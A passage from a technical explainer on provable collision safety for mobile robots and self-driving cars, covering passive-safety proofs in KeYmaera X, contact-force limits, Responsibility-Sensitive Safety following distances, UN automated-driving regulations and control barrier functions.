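s ≠ 0 → ‖p − o‖ > 0.

Its behaviour assumption is the speed limit V, as described earlier.

The distance the robot needs is determined by its worst case, in which someone comes straight towards it just after it has decided to accelerate.

1. Until its next decision, up to ε seconds later, the robot travels εs + Aε²/2 and reaches a speed of s + Aε.
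2. It then brakes to a stop, which takes another (s + Aε)/b seconds and a distance of (s + Aε)²/2b. Multiplied out, this distance is s²/2b + (A/b)(Aε²/2 + εs).
3. Meanwhile the person walks for ε + (s + Aε)/b seconds at speed V, and covers Vs/b + (A/b + 1)εV.

Added together, these make

s²/2b + Vs/b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + ε(s + V)).

With the numbers above, the robot takes up to 0.65 seconds to stop, and a person moving at V = 2 m/s can come 1.3 m closer in that time. The clear distance therefore grows from 0.41 m to 1.71 m, most of which allows for the person's movement.

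The proof uses a condition that holds at the start and that every cycle of the controller preserves:

s ≠ 0 → ‖p − o‖ > s²/2b + Vs/b.

The right-hand side is the distance the robot needs if it brakes at once, which is 1.25 m in the example. While the robot brakes, this distance shrinks at s + V metres per second. The gap to the person can't shrink faster, so braking preserves the condition. The robot may accelerate only if the full 1.71 m is clear, and then the condition still holds when it next decides. The robot starts at rest, so the condition holds initially whoever is nearby.

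KeYmaera X checked this in about four and a half minutes, using a 12-line script and 51,956 elementary steps. The result covers every value of the parameters and every robot that drives forwards along arcs. To simplify the arithmetic, the model uses the larger of the distances along two fixed axes. If the person stands diagonally to those axes, the robot may have to keep up to 1.41 times the distance in the formula.

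Mitsch and colleagues also proved versions with fewer idealisations. Each changes the formula, and the table gives the result for the example.

| Version of passive safety | Clear distance |
|---|---|
| Basic version, robot accelerates | 1.71 m |
| Robot only holds its speed | 1.55 m |
| Robot knows its position to within 10 cm | 1.81 m |
| Robot knows its speed to within 0.1 m/s | 1.88 m |
| Brakes and motor may deliver only half of what the controller commands | 3.11 m |

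Poor brakes matter far more than poor measurements here, because a robot that takes longer to stop also gives the person more time to approach. Two further proofs need no extra distance. In one, people may change direction as often as they like between the robot's decisions. In the other, the robot tracks any number of people, each with a separate speed limit, though that proof was done in KeYmaera, the predecessor of KeYmaera X.

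### What passive safety costs in a corridor

Mitsch and colleagues also solved their formulas for the robot's maximum safe speed. With braking and acceleration both at 1 m/s² and a delay of 0.05 seconds, a robot can travel at 1.48 m/s when the nearest obstacle is stationary and 1.25 m away. If the obstacle may move at 1 m/s, the limit falls to 0.77 m/s. With 0.25 m of clearance, as in a doorway, the limit is 0.61 m/s for a stationary obstacle and just over 0.1 m/s for one that may move. A faster robot with a slower controller cannot go through the doorway at all if the people around it may move at 2 m/s.

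The robot must also slow down for people it can't see. If someone could step out of a doorway half a metre from its path, the delivery robot in the example may pass at no more than 0.16 m/s. At the 2011 Robotics: Science and Systems workshop *Guaranteeing Motion Safety for Robots*, L'Espérance, Kazemi and Gupta identified hidden areas as a main reason designers cannot guarantee safety indoors, and discussed the implications for building design. Installing a mirror or a glass door could raise the robot's safe speed more than improving its planner would.

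*Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views* (Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi, 2012) describes PassAvoid, a collision-avoidance method for a robot that sees only part of its unknown surroundings. The method replaces the inevitable collision state with a braking inevitable collision state, from which every braking manoeuvre leads to a collision before the robot stops. At each time step, PassAvoid picks a control that keeps the robot out of such states.

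Checking for braking inevitable collision states solves the problem of reachable sets filling the corridor, because the check covers only the time until the robot stops. A robot already at rest is never in such a state. Mitsch and colleagues object that PassAvoid was validated only in simulation, and offer their machine-checked proofs as stronger evidence.

### Passive friendly safety

A passively safe robot can stop where another agent cannot avoid hitting it. Mitsch, Quesel and Platzer give the example of a robot that stops right in front of a train. Because the robot is at rest when the train hits it, the collision is the train's fault under passive safety.

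Passive friendly safety requires the robot to leave the others enough room to stop:

s ≠ 0 → ‖p − o‖ > V²/2b_o + τV.

Here b_o is the weakest braking the robot should expect from the other agent, and τ is that agent's longest reaction time. The agent covers τV before it reacts and V²/(2b_o) while it brakes, so the robot must add both distances to the passive-safety distance. For a person who moves at 2 m/s, takes half a second to react and slows at 2 m/s², each term adds 1 m, so the robot needs 3.71 m instead of 1.71 m. If the same person is pushing a heavy trolley and can slow at only 0.5 m/s², the total is 6.71 m. For a train at 100 km/h that brakes at 1 m/s², the braking term alone is 386 m.

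One half of the proof shows that the robot keeps the extra room in every run of the model. The other half shows that, once the robot is at rest, the other agent has at least one way to stop without a collision. In this half the agent may brake but not swerve, because Mitsch and colleagues did not want a robot that forces cars at a junction to change lanes. The theorem establishes that the agent can avoid the robot, but whether it does so is up to the agent.

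The friendly promise requires more assumptions than passive safety, since the designer needs b_o and τ as well as V. A passively safe robot can start from rest whoever is nearby, provided that it waits for enough room before moving. The proof of the friendly promise requires the extra room from the beginning, even while the robot is at rest, so it doesn't cover a delivery robot that switches on while someone is walking past its charging point.

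### Passive orientation safety

A passively safe robot must stop when anyone comes near, even from behind. If a person walks up behind it, the robot stops in front of them, although driving on would increase the gap. Many robots also cannot detect people behind them.

Passive orientation safety limits the robot's responsibility to what it can see. While it moves, one of two things must hold for every obstacle. Either the robot is not touching the obstacle, or the obstacle was out of view when the robot chose its present curve and the robot has stayed within the area it could see then. In symbols,

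s ≠ 0 → ‖p − o‖ > 0 or (Visible ≤ 0 and |β| < γ).

Visible is positive if the robot could see the obstacle when it chose its curve, γ is the angular width of its view, and β is the angle it has since turned through along the curve. This guarantee is weaker than passive safety, which is the special case where the robot's view is unlimited.

The robot keeps the usual passive-safety distance from everyone in view. It must also be able to stop before its curve takes it out of the area it has seen, because somebody may be standing just beyond the edge. For a curve of radius r this means

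γ|r| > s²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εs).

With a view 90° wide, the robot in the example may not take a curve tighter than 0.26 m.

The promise assumes that anyone out of view will keep clear of the robot until they come into view. Drivers in marked lanes do roughly that. Mitsch and colleagues expect no collisions if everybody takes responsibility for the 180° ahead of them. But Mitsch, Quesel and Platzer had already noted that rules of this type can fail when both parties turn suddenly. Suppose a robot is heading north and a person just behind its right shoulder is heading east. Neither is in the 180° ahead of the other. If the robot swings right and the person swings left, they can collide before either has time to look again, and neither is at fault under the rule. People on foot can turn that quickly, so a robot in an office corridor should have all-round sensors and make the ordinary passive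 promise.

### Where blame is a poor guide

A proof about guilt depends on a sound rule for assigning guilt, and Mitsch, Quesel and Platzer describe several collisions in which simple rules assign it wrongly. When two robots drive into each other head-on, both are guilty, so a rule can't assume that each collision has only one culprit. The culprit may also not be part of the collision. If one car cuts in front of another, the second may swerve and hit a third while the first drives away untouched. Several robots might also cause a collision together through uncoordinated actions, none of which looks wrong to the robot that takes it. Mitsch, Quesel and Platzer leave this last case as an open problem.

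The moment of impact may not show who was at fault either. A car that cuts in and is struck from behind looks the same at that moment as a car struck by a driver who has fallen asleep. Only the preceding seconds distinguish them, so the model has to record what each party did. It also needs an agreed spatial structure, such as lanes or a rule about who gives way at a junction, and the resulting duties must not be circular. If two agents may each rely on the other to give way, both can follow the rules and still collide. Traffic law supplies much of this structure on roads, but corridors and living rooms have very little.

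Passive and passive friendly safety avoid most of these difficulties because they refer only to speeds and distances. Their drawback is that a stationary robot (s = 0) always satisfies both. Neither requires a robot to get out of the way, so it can block a fire exit or stand on a level crossing without violating either condition. Being stationary also doesn't protect people who run into the robot, as when drivers have hit stopped robotaxis. It removes only the robot's share of the impact speed, which is most of the speed when a fast robot meets a slow walker but very little when a cyclist meets a delivery robot.

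All of these promises also assume that the robot can stop and stay still. An aeroplane cannot stop in the air. A two-legged or two-wheeled robot has to keep moving its joints or wheels to stay upright, and if it cuts power to its motors it may fall on the person it was meant to protect. For the run-time monitors they generate from their proofs, Mitsch and colleagues suggest stopping the robot or cutting its power as fail-safe actions, which suit a wheeled robot with a low centre of gravity. For other machines, the designer needs a different state that the machine can hold indefinitely without harming anyone, such as a holding pattern in reserved airspace or a stable crouch, and must prove that the machine can always reach it in time. An aeroplane in a holding pattern is still moving, so the proof must also assume that others stay out of that airspace.

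### Whether the robot still gets anywhere

Mitsch and colleagues also proved liveness properties for their controllers. On an empty straight lane, the robot can reach a waypoint and stop there without overshooting if the target area is long enough for its approach speed. At an approach speed of 0.5 m/s, with the braking and delay of the running example, the area must be a little over 11 cm long.

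A second proof covers the case where another agent crosses the robot's path. The model requires the agent to keep moving at or above some minimum speed, so it cannot block the crossing forever. Under that assumption, there is at least one run in which the robot gets past, and the two are never at the crossing together in any run.

The robot may not take such a run even if one exists. To guarantee an arrival time, Mitsch and colleagues had to replace the controller with one that accelerates as soon as the way is clear. If the other agent is 5 m from the crossing and moves at 0.5 m/s or more, it passes the crossing within 10 seconds. A robot waiting 2 m away that accelerates at 1 m/s² then needs up to 2.1 seconds more.

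If we cannot assume even this much help from others, Mitsch, Quesel and Platzer suggest requiring only that the robot has made a reasonable effort to reach its goal. This promise is easier to keep but much harder to write as a formula.

### Permitting gentle contact

Some robots have to touch people. A robot that helps someone into a jacket must bring the armhole within a few centimetres of the arm, and a planner that forbids all contact will often find no permitted movement. For these robots, another way to weaken the promise is to allow contact but limit how hard it may be.

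Li, Figueroa and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Safe and Efficient Motion Planning with Uncertain Human Dynamics*, built a planner at MIT on this definition. A state counts as safe if the robot and the person are not touching, or if the impact would be mild enough. They measure the impact by

Ω = (e + 1)‖v_R − v_H‖ / (1/m_R + 1/m_H)

and require Ω ≤ Ω_max. The two velocities and masses belong to the robot and the person, and e describes how strongly they rebound, from 0 for not at all to 1 for a perfect bounce. Li, Figueroa and colleagues call Ω the maximum impact force, but the formula gives an impulse, which is force multiplied by time. Suppose that a robot with a moving mass of 10 kg touches a 4 kg arm without rebounding. A limit of 1 kg·m/s then allows a relative speed of 0.35 m/s.

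The planner predicts a region that should contain the person's hand and another that should contain the hand's velocity. It accepts a movement if the robot stays outside the first region, or if the impact would be mild for every velocity in the second. In simulations with 15 kinds of human behaviour, the planner reached its goal in significantly fewer steps than a version that had to avoid all contact, and neither version caused an unsafe collision. In a trial where a real robot dressed one person, the planner took 11 steps and 29 seconds, while the stricter version took 49 steps and 224 seconds.

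The speed-up is large, but a test with one subject provides little evidence about safety. The guarantee is also probabilistic, and it depends on the demanding assumptions that the person responds to the robot in a smooth and repeatable way and comes to no harm once the robot stops. The regions that the theorem requires were too large for the robot to complete its tasks, so Li, Figueroa and colleagues used smaller ones in the experiments, and the theorem therefore does not cover the robot they tested.

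Industry limits the force and pressure of collisions. In February 2025, ISO published the second edition of ISO 10218-2, the international standard for industrial robot applications (ISO, 2025). It incorporates the rules for collaborative robots, which work beside people without a fence, from the earlier ISO/TS 15066. In SICK's *More safety for humans and machines*, Markus Bechtel calls the force and pressure limits a key element of those rules. IBF Solutions explains that pressure limits matter most for sharp edges, such as a tool or workpiece, and force limits for broad surfaces, such as the robot's arm.

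The standard also distinguishes transient contact, in which the robot pushes a body part that can move away, from quasi-static contact, in which it clamps the body part against something. Stopping may also be unsafe during clamping, because an arm that stops while pinning someone's hand to a table can keep pressing, so the robot has to release the hand as well.

A planner can turn a force limit into a speed limit by treating the contact as a spring. If the robot and the body part together act like a mass m, and the contact has stiffness k, the energy of motion mv²/2 becomes F²/2k at the deepest point, so the peak force is

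F = v√(mk).

For a 10 kg robot and a 40 kg torso, m is 8 kg. With a contact stiffness of 25,000 N/m and a force limit of 150 N (figures chosen for illustration, not taken from the standard), the relative speed may be at most 0.34 m/s. Padding that cuts the stiffness to a quarter doubles the allowed speed.

But v is a relative speed, and the robot controls only its own part of it. Someone who walks into a stationary robot at 1.5 m/s is moving at more than four times the limit in this example. Around people who walk freely, a designer can promise that the robot will not be moving faster than the limit when contact occurs, but not that every contact will be gentle. This weakens passive safety a little further, since the robot need only be slow enough at contact instead of at rest, but it lets the robot keep working close to people.

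The contact limits in the standard are not binding. *STN EN ISO 10218-2* (2025), the Slovak edition of the European text, describes the standard as one voluntary way to meet the EU's Machinery Directive. ISO also excludes applications that the public or non-working adults can access. If a corridor is open to visitors, citing the standard's limits is therefore not enough, and the designer has to show separately what force the frailest person likely to be there can withstand.

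## Fixing what may be assumed about other agents

Passive safety and the other guarantees a robot can meet depend on numbers that describe other people, such as their top speed V. A theorem prover will accept any value for them. If the designer of the delivery robot sets V at 0.5 m/s, the proof succeeds, but almost everyone in the corridor walks faster than that, so the theorem covers very few of them. The designer has to justify the numbers separately from the proof.

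RSS is a worked example of such a defence for road traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues started from the duty of care in tort law, the law on compensation for harm. Anyone whose actions could hurt others owes them reasonable care, and courts decide case by case what is reasonable. RSS replaces that open standard with formulas that must meet three requirements. They must be sound, meaning that they agree with how people interpret the law. They must be useful, so that the car can drive without blocking traffic. A rule that lets a car change lanes only if nobody else has to adjust would fail this requirement in most societies. It must also be practical to verify that a car obeys the formulas, which is hard if an action that looks harmless now can make the car cause an accident much later.

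RSS consists of five rules, each of which its formulas make precise:

1. Do not hit another vehicle from behind.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Wait for others to give you the right of way, and never take it.
4. Take care where visibility is limited.
5. Avoid an accident whenever you can do so without causing another.

### The safe following distance

The first rule has the simplest formula. Two cars drive one behind the other in a single lane, and neither ever reverses. The rear car travels at v_r and the front car at v_f. In the worst case, the front car suddenly brakes at b_f, the hardest braking the model allows. The rear car may accelerate at up to A during its response time ρ, and then brakes at b or harder.

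1. During the response time, the rear car covers v_r ρ + Aρ²/2 and reaches a speed of v_r + Aρ.
2. It then needs (v_r + Aρ)²/2b to stop.
3. The front car covers v_f²/2b_f before it stops.

The gap must be larger than the difference:

d_min = v_r ρ + Aρ²/2 + (v_r + Aρ)²/2b − v_f²/2b_f,

or zero if this is negative. The first three terms add up to the clear distance that a robot needs in front of a stationary obstacle. RSS subtracts the last term because the front car cannot stop on the spot.

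Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s. The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during its response time of 0.5 seconds, then brakes at 4 m/s². The front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.25 m before it brakes and 55.1 m while braking, and the front car covers 25 m if it brakes as hard as assumed possible. The safe distance is therefore about 40.4 m, or about two seconds of driving at 20 m/s.

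The formula compares only the places where the two cars stop, which is enough if the front car can brake harder than the rear car. Once their speeds are equal, the front car is slower from then on, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped. If the rear car can brake harder, the cars can be closest before they stop. Take a rear car at 20 m/s that brakes at 10 m/s² without delay, and a front car at 15 m/s that brakes at 5 m/s². The formula gives zero, but the gap shrinks by 2.5 m before the speeds match. *ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for generating test scenarios, adds a term for this case, (v_r − v_f)²/2(b − b_f), and uses whichever result is larger. A delivery robot with good brakes that follows someone pushing a heavy trolley needs the extra term.

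### The inductive proof

RSS calls a situation dangerous when the gap is smaller than d_min. The duty to carry out the proper response begins at that moment, though a collision may still be a long way off. During the response time, the rear car may do anything except accelerate harder than A. After that, it must brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it is standing still in a dangerous situation, it must not start. The front car's only duty is not to brake harder than b_f.

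The proof that the rear car never hits the front car divides time into intervals and shows that each one begins safely and contains no collision.

1. Before the rear car first moves, it cannot have hit anyone from behind. The proper response lets it start only when the gap is safe.
2. Suppose that the gap is safe at some later moment. If it stays safe for ever, no collision can happen, because two cars must be dangerously close before they touch.
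3. Otherwise there is a first moment at which the gap becomes dangerous. The gap is then exactly d_min, which is by definition enough for the proper response to work.
4. The response ends when the gap is safe again or when the rear car has stopped. If it has stopped, it waits until the gap is safe. Either way, the next stretch begins safely and the argument repeats.

In the example, the response begins when the gap is 40.4 m. Half a second later, the rear car is doing 21 m/s, the front car is doing 16 m/s, and the gap is 39.1 m. The rear car needs 55.1 m to stop and the front car needs 16 m. The difference equals the gap, so the rear car stops just behind the front car.

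Because the induction covers all later times, the car only has to compare the current gap with d_min and does not have to search through possible futures.

### Cutting in, and other people's mistakes

RSS defines a safe sideways distance in the same way. It assumes that both cars drift towards each other during the response time and then stop drifting, and it requires a small margin μ between them at the end. If a car drifts at 1 m/s towards a neighbour that is holding its line, and sideways acceleration is at most 0.2 m/s² and sideways braking at least 0.8 m/s², the safe sideways distance is 1.3 m plus μ.

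Under RSS, two cars are in danger only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, and the proper response depends on which distance became unsafe last. If one car was following another, the rear car must brake. If they were in neighbouring lanes, any car moving sideways towards the other must stop doing so. The same test distinguishes a reckless cut-in from a collision caused by a sleeping driver behind, one of the puzzles about blame that Mitsch, Quesel and Platzer raised. The driver who cut in is responsible if the sideways distance became unsafe last, and the driver behind is responsible if the lengthwise distance did.

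The fifth rule applies when another car fails to make its proper response. The robot predicts that this car will keep its present acceleration, and looks for a manoeuvre that would avoid a collision and end the danger. If such a manoeuvre exists and respects the robot's duties towards every other car, the robot must make it. The rule doesn't guarantee success, because the other driver may change acceleration or leave the robot no legal manoeuvre.

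### One pair at a time

Even on a busy road, the RSS proof considers cars one pair at a time. Each car that the robot might run into sets an upper limit on the robot's acceleration, so the robot can satisfy them all by obeying the lowest. A car close behind limits how hard the robot may brake. In the example, the car ahead may require braking of at least 4 m/s² and the car behind allows at most 8 m/s², so braking anywhere in that range satisfies both.

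This works only if the rules are chosen carefully. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider adding a seemingly helpful rule that a car should speed up a little when another approaches fast from behind. A car with a braking car ahead and a fast one behind would then have to brake and accelerate at the same time. The designer would have to analyse all the cars together, which takes much more computation and a different proof.

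Such contradictions can return where roads with different shapes cross or merge, because driving straight along one may mean moving sideways relative to the other. RSS uses separate definitions and right-of-way rules there. For example, a car on the main road need not brake merely because another is approaching the stop sign on a side road.

### What follows if everyone complies

RSS contains two results that are easy to confuse. The first is that a car that always makes the proper response will not hit the car in front, provided that the front car brakes no harder than b_f and never reverses. The second is that if every car on a multi-lane road makes the proper response, no two of them collide.

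Universal compliance also helps make the braking assumption true. A car that hits a stationary lorry stops much faster than its brakes could stop it, which exceeds any plausible limit b_f. If everyone complies, the car ahead doesn't hit the lorry. On a road shared with careless drivers, only the first result applies to the robot, and its proof fails whenever the driver in front crashes. The robot also has no protection against being hit from behind.

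### What each parameter buys

The table changes the 20 m/s example in one respect at a time, except for the last two rows, which describe a wet road.

| Change | Safe distance | What the designer must be able to show |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m | The four original values |
| Response time of 1 s | 56.5 m | The computer never takes longer than 1 s |
| No acceleration while responding | 35.0 m | The car stops accelerating at once |
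| Own braking of 6 m/s² | 22.0 m | Its tyres and brakes always deliver this |
| Front car brakes at up to 10 m/s² | 45.4 m | No car ahead brakes harder than 10 m/s² |
| No limit on the front car's braking | 65.4 m | Nothing about the front car's brakes |
| Own braking halved to 2 m/s² | 95.5 m | The front car may have kept its grip |
| Braking of both cars halved | 70.5 m | The front car has lost as much grip |

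Only b_f is an assumption about another agent, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the rear car cannot know its true value. A higher b_f makes the model valid in more real cases but lengthens every gap. With no limit on b_f, the car would have to treat everything ahead of it as stationary, and normal traffic could not flow.

The designer should also work out what happens when the assumption fails. If the robot keeps a gap of 40.4 m and the front car brakes at 10 m/s², the gap is 5 m too short. In the worst case, the robot hits the stopped car at 6.3 m/s, or 23 km/h. If the front car hits a lorry and stops instantly, the robot's impact speed rises to 14.1 m/s, or 51 km/h. A designer might accept the first outcome as a rare event but still want the robot to keep a larger gap wherever the second is likely.

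Better brakes on the robot can let the designer assume less about other cars. If the robot can brake at 6 m/s², it needs a gap of only 47.0 m, even with no assumed limit on how hard the front car brakes. That is 6.6 m more than the original gap, but the designer no longer has to defend any claim about other cars' brakes. The designer can test the robot's brakes on a track, but can't test those of every car it will follow.

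The designer can also measure the car's response time, though it may vary during a journey. In *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services*, Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz (2026) consider a car that sends part of its planning to a remote computer over a wireless link, which lengthens its response time. They add a "guarded" state between safe and dangerous, in which the gap is too short for the remote computer's response time but long enough for the car to switch back to its own computer and respond. If the car responds in 0.5 seconds by itself and 0.8 seconds through the remote computer, and needs 0.05 seconds to switch, then the guarded state in the 20 m/s example covers gaps between 42 and 50 m. Within that range the car keeps using the remote computer but prepares to switch. If the gap falls below the range, the car switches to its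 own computer and makes the proper response.

### The machine-checked version

Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, formalised RSS in KeYmaera X, the theorem prover behind the passive-safety proofs. Their model leaves each car free to choose any acceleration within its limits while the gap is safe, and requires the proper response otherwise. The proof rests on a condition that every cycle of the controller preserves. With x_r and x_f for the positions of the two cars, it is

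x_r + v_r²/2b ≤ x_f + v_f²/2b_f,

which means that the rear car would stop no further along the road than the front car.

Strauss and Mitsch proved that this prevents collisions between cars driving in the same direction, and that a similar result holds for cars driving towards each other in one lane. They also proved that the distances are minimal, meaning that if the cars start with even slightly less room, the worst behaviour the model allows leads to a collision. A designer who wants shorter distances therefore has to change a parameter, since a better proof can't reduce them.

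The verified model allows a range of accelerations, but a real car needs a program that picks one. Strauss and Mitsch therefore proved that a specific controller for the safe state, with the rear car accelerating and the front car braking as hard as allowed, stays within the verified range. They then translated such controllers into Python and proved that the translation adds no new behaviour, though this second proof treats the computer's rounded numbers as exact.

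In simulation, a deliberately faulty controller kept accelerating for one time step after it should have begun the proper response, and the rear car hit the front car. A monitor derived from the formal model raised an alarm at the faulty step, early enough for the proper response to have prevented the crash. Another simulation compared response times of 1 and 6 seconds for oncoming cars, and the cars stopped much further apart with the longer setting.

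The formalisation covers only lengthwise motion, and Strauss and Mitsch leave sideways motion to future work. The proofs do not carry over easily to sideways motion, because a car has to stop before it can reverse but can drift left and then right without stopping in between. An assessor who reads that RSS has a machine-checked proof should therefore ask about rule 2, which covers cut-ins and still rests on the pen-and-paper proof by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues.

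### Criticisms of RSS

Ruan and colleagues call the RSS distances intentionally conservative. For their test scenarios, they instead calculate the distance at which braking can no longer prevent a collision, assuming no response time and both cars braking as hard as they physically can. If both cars can brake at 8 m/s² and travel at the same speed, that distance is zero, compared with 40.4 m under RSS. At any gap in between, the situation counts as dangerous under RSS, although a perfect driver could still avoid a crash. They consider this caution desirable in a car on the road and object to it only for test scenarios, where it would rule out the near misses they want to study. A real robot needs a larger gap than their calculated minimum because it has a response time and can't count on perfect brakes.

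*Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2025) makes a second criticism, that RSS can hold a driver responsible for departing from the proper response even if the departure helped somebody else. For example, RSS could blame a driver who is already too close to the car ahead and speeds up to make room for a fast car behind.

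Their alternative measures how far one agent's action shrinks another's options. For each agent they choose an expected move, such as carrying on at the same speed. They then count the collision-free actions the second agent has after the first agent's actual move and compare that with the number it would have had after the expected move. In their example, a robot cuts across a pedestrian's path and removes 30% of the pedestrian's options, which gives the robot a score of 0.3. The pedestrian slows down and increases the robot's options by 10%, which gives the pedestrian a score of −0.1.

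The two approaches can assign responsibility differently in an ordinary rear-end collision. In another example, one agent accelerates towards a second that is gently slowing down, and they collide. Under RSS, only the rear agent would be responsible, as long as the front one brakes within the limit. George and colleagues find that the rear agent removed half of the front agent's options and the front agent removed a fifth of the rear agent's, so both partly caused the collision.

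Their measure is finer-grained than a rule that treats every departure as a fault, but it cannot replace RSS in a safety proof. It describes who influenced whom, so a collision can still happen when scores are low. If two agents accelerate from opposite sides towards a third standing between them, each scores zero, because the other would have hit the third agent anyway. The scores also depend on someone's choice of expected move, and the calculation is too slow to use while driving. George and colleagues suggest using the RSS proper response as the expected move. A designer could then use RSS to control the robot and the new measure to analyse incidents afterwards.

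RSS allows some helpful departures, since its fifth rule requires evasive action, but it forbids those that would break a duty to a third car. This is a real drawback, though a freer rule would bring back the contradictions that pairwise checking avoids.

George and colleagues also doubt that rules modelled on today's drivers suit roads where machines and people have different senses, reactions and brakes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had anticipated this objection, noting that the parameters can differ between robots and human drivers, and between dry, wet and icy roads. That is a good answer for the robot's own parameters, but it works less well for b_f, because the robot may be unable to tell a worn-out van from a new car with excellent tyres. In mixed traffic, the proof therefore holds only if the designer sets b_f for the best brakes on the road. On a wet road, the designer should not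 lower b_f merely because the robot has lost grip, which is why the table gives 95.5 m as well as 70.5 m.

### Who decides what is reasonable

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the parameters, because these values determine what drivers may expect of one another. Standards bodies and regulators have so far done this only in part.

In 2022 the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 2846, a standard that sets out which assumptions about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users a safety model must include in a range of driving situations. When following another car, for example, the model must assume some limit on how hard that car may brake. The standard does not prescribe the values, so two manufacturers can both follow it and leave very different gaps to the car ahead.

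An older United Nations rule does give numbers for cars that keep their lane on motorways without the driver's constant attention. UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, requires a gap of at least 26.7 m at 60 km/h in the version that Lexploria reproduces. With the parameters of the example above, RSS would require 30.2 m behind a car at the same speed. With the other parameters unchanged, the UN gap is enough only if the car ahead brakes at no more than about 6.6 m/s². A fixed following distance thus depends on an assumption about the other car's behaviour, even if nobody has written it down.

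Regulation 157 also distinguishes accidents that the automated car must avoid from those it need not. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* explains that the regulation does this with two driver models, which cover three types of motorway event. If the model driver could have prevented the accident, the automated car must prevent it too.

A broader UN regulation sets a more general standard. An automated driving system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver and must not create unreasonable risk, according to the law firm Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use*. The regulation relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

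That comparison still needs an interpretation. A British proposal of May 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), would have manufacturers explain how they apply it. They may compare the system with a model of a reference driver or assess its behaviour directly. Another draft, which GlobalAutoRegs lists under the same title, adds that nobody should presume one approach better than the others. The manufacturer therefore proposes the assumptions and has to defend them to the approval authority.

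In June 2026, UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) announced that a UN forum had adopted the rules. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that identical rules were put to two votes because two international agreements cover different groups of countries. Countries in the 1958 agreement accept each other's vehicle approvals, but the 1998 agreement, which includes the United States, Canada and China, has no such mutual recognition.

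The version under the 1958 agreement, UN Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force as of early December 2026. Under the notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months, by the end of January 2027. CTV News reports that there are 62 parties, so 13 objections would stop it. Countries may also add detail of their own. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that China is drafting mandatory standards with more specific technical requirements.

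These rules apply to road vehicles, so the designer of an indoor delivery robot cannot take a value for V from them. The designer has to measure how fast people move in the building, choose a limit above nearly all of the measurements, and work out how hard the robot could hit somebody who exceeds it. An assessor should expect to see all of this in writing, with the name of whoever accepted the remaining risk.

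### When people learn that the robot always yields

Measurements of people's behavior taken before the robot arrives may not stay valid, because people who meet it every day will notice that it always stops for them. Many pedestrians wait for human drivers because stepping in front of them carries some risk. A robot with a credible guarantee removes that risk, so pedestrians have less reason to wait.

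The safety proof still holds if no one moves faster than V, whether people walk in front of the robot by accident or on purpose. But the robot makes slower progress. Suppose another car cuts in 20 m ahead of an RSS car travelling at 20 m/s, and then holds the same speed. The RSS car has to fall back 20.4 m to restore its 40.4 m gap, which delays it by about one second, so sixty such drivers would delay it by about a minute.

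Delays at a crossing can grow much faster. Suppose the delivery robot needs five clear seconds to cross a busy corridor, and people pass at random, one per second on average. If three in four of them give way to the robot, it waits about 5 seconds on average. If people learn that they don't have to give way and they all stop doing so, the average wait rises to about 142 seconds. The promise to deliver parcels on time then fails, even though nobody has exceeded any limit in the safety proof.

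Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues require a useful driving policy partly because a car that is too defensive confuses other drivers and blocks traffic. George and colleagues describe four agents whose paths cross and who end up in gridlock if they all move too cautiously. Right-of-way rules help, because a car with priority need not slow down for everyone who might pull out. But the fifth rule limits this benefit, because a driver who pulls out anyway can count on the robot to brake if it can do so legally, and so gains a place in the queue by breaking the rules.

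The designer can't solve this by making the robot occasionally refuse to yield, because a robot that might hit somebody no longer satisfies the hard constraint. The robot can, however, be as assertive as the proof allows. For example, if it can still stop in time, it may edge forward slowly to show that it is trying to cross, instead of waiting further back. A building manager can give the robot a marked lane or a crossing signal, and a road operator can use a self-driving car's recordings to penalise drivers who repeatedly force it to brake.

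People's habits around the robot also affect which assumptions the designer can trust. The limit V depends mainly on how fast people can move, which changes little as they get used to a robot. An assumption that nobody steps out less than two metres in front of a moving vehicle depends on people's caution, and people become less cautious around a robot that reliably yields. If the proof uses such an assumption, the designer has to measure people's behaviour again after they have had a few months to get used to the robot.

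## Enforcing the constraint in the control loop

Even after the designer has fixed limits on what people may do, the robot still needs a rule for every control cycle. A safe set is a collection of states, but a controller chooses actions. The route planner will sometimes choose an action that leads out of the set. A control barrier function (CBF) turns the constraint on states into a limit on the next action. A safety filter checks each of the planner's commands against that limit and changes only those that break it.

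### The barrier condition

The designer writes the constraint as h(x) ≥ 0, as before, and allows only actions for which

ḣ ≥ −α(h).

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes, and α is a function that increases with h and is zero when h is zero. The simplest choice is a constant times h. The examples below call that constant α, so the condition becomes ḣ ≥ −αh. With α = 1 per second, h may fall at up to 4 m/s when it is 4 m, at up to 0.1 m/s when it is 0.1 m, and not at all when it is zero.

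If h falls exactly as fast as the condition allows, it follows the curve h(0)e^(−αt), which approaches zero without reaching it. Any other permitted behaviour keeps h on or above that curve. For a general α, *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) relies on Nagumo's theorem, which states that, for a smooth h, the system cannot leave the set if h never decreases at the boundary, where h = 0.

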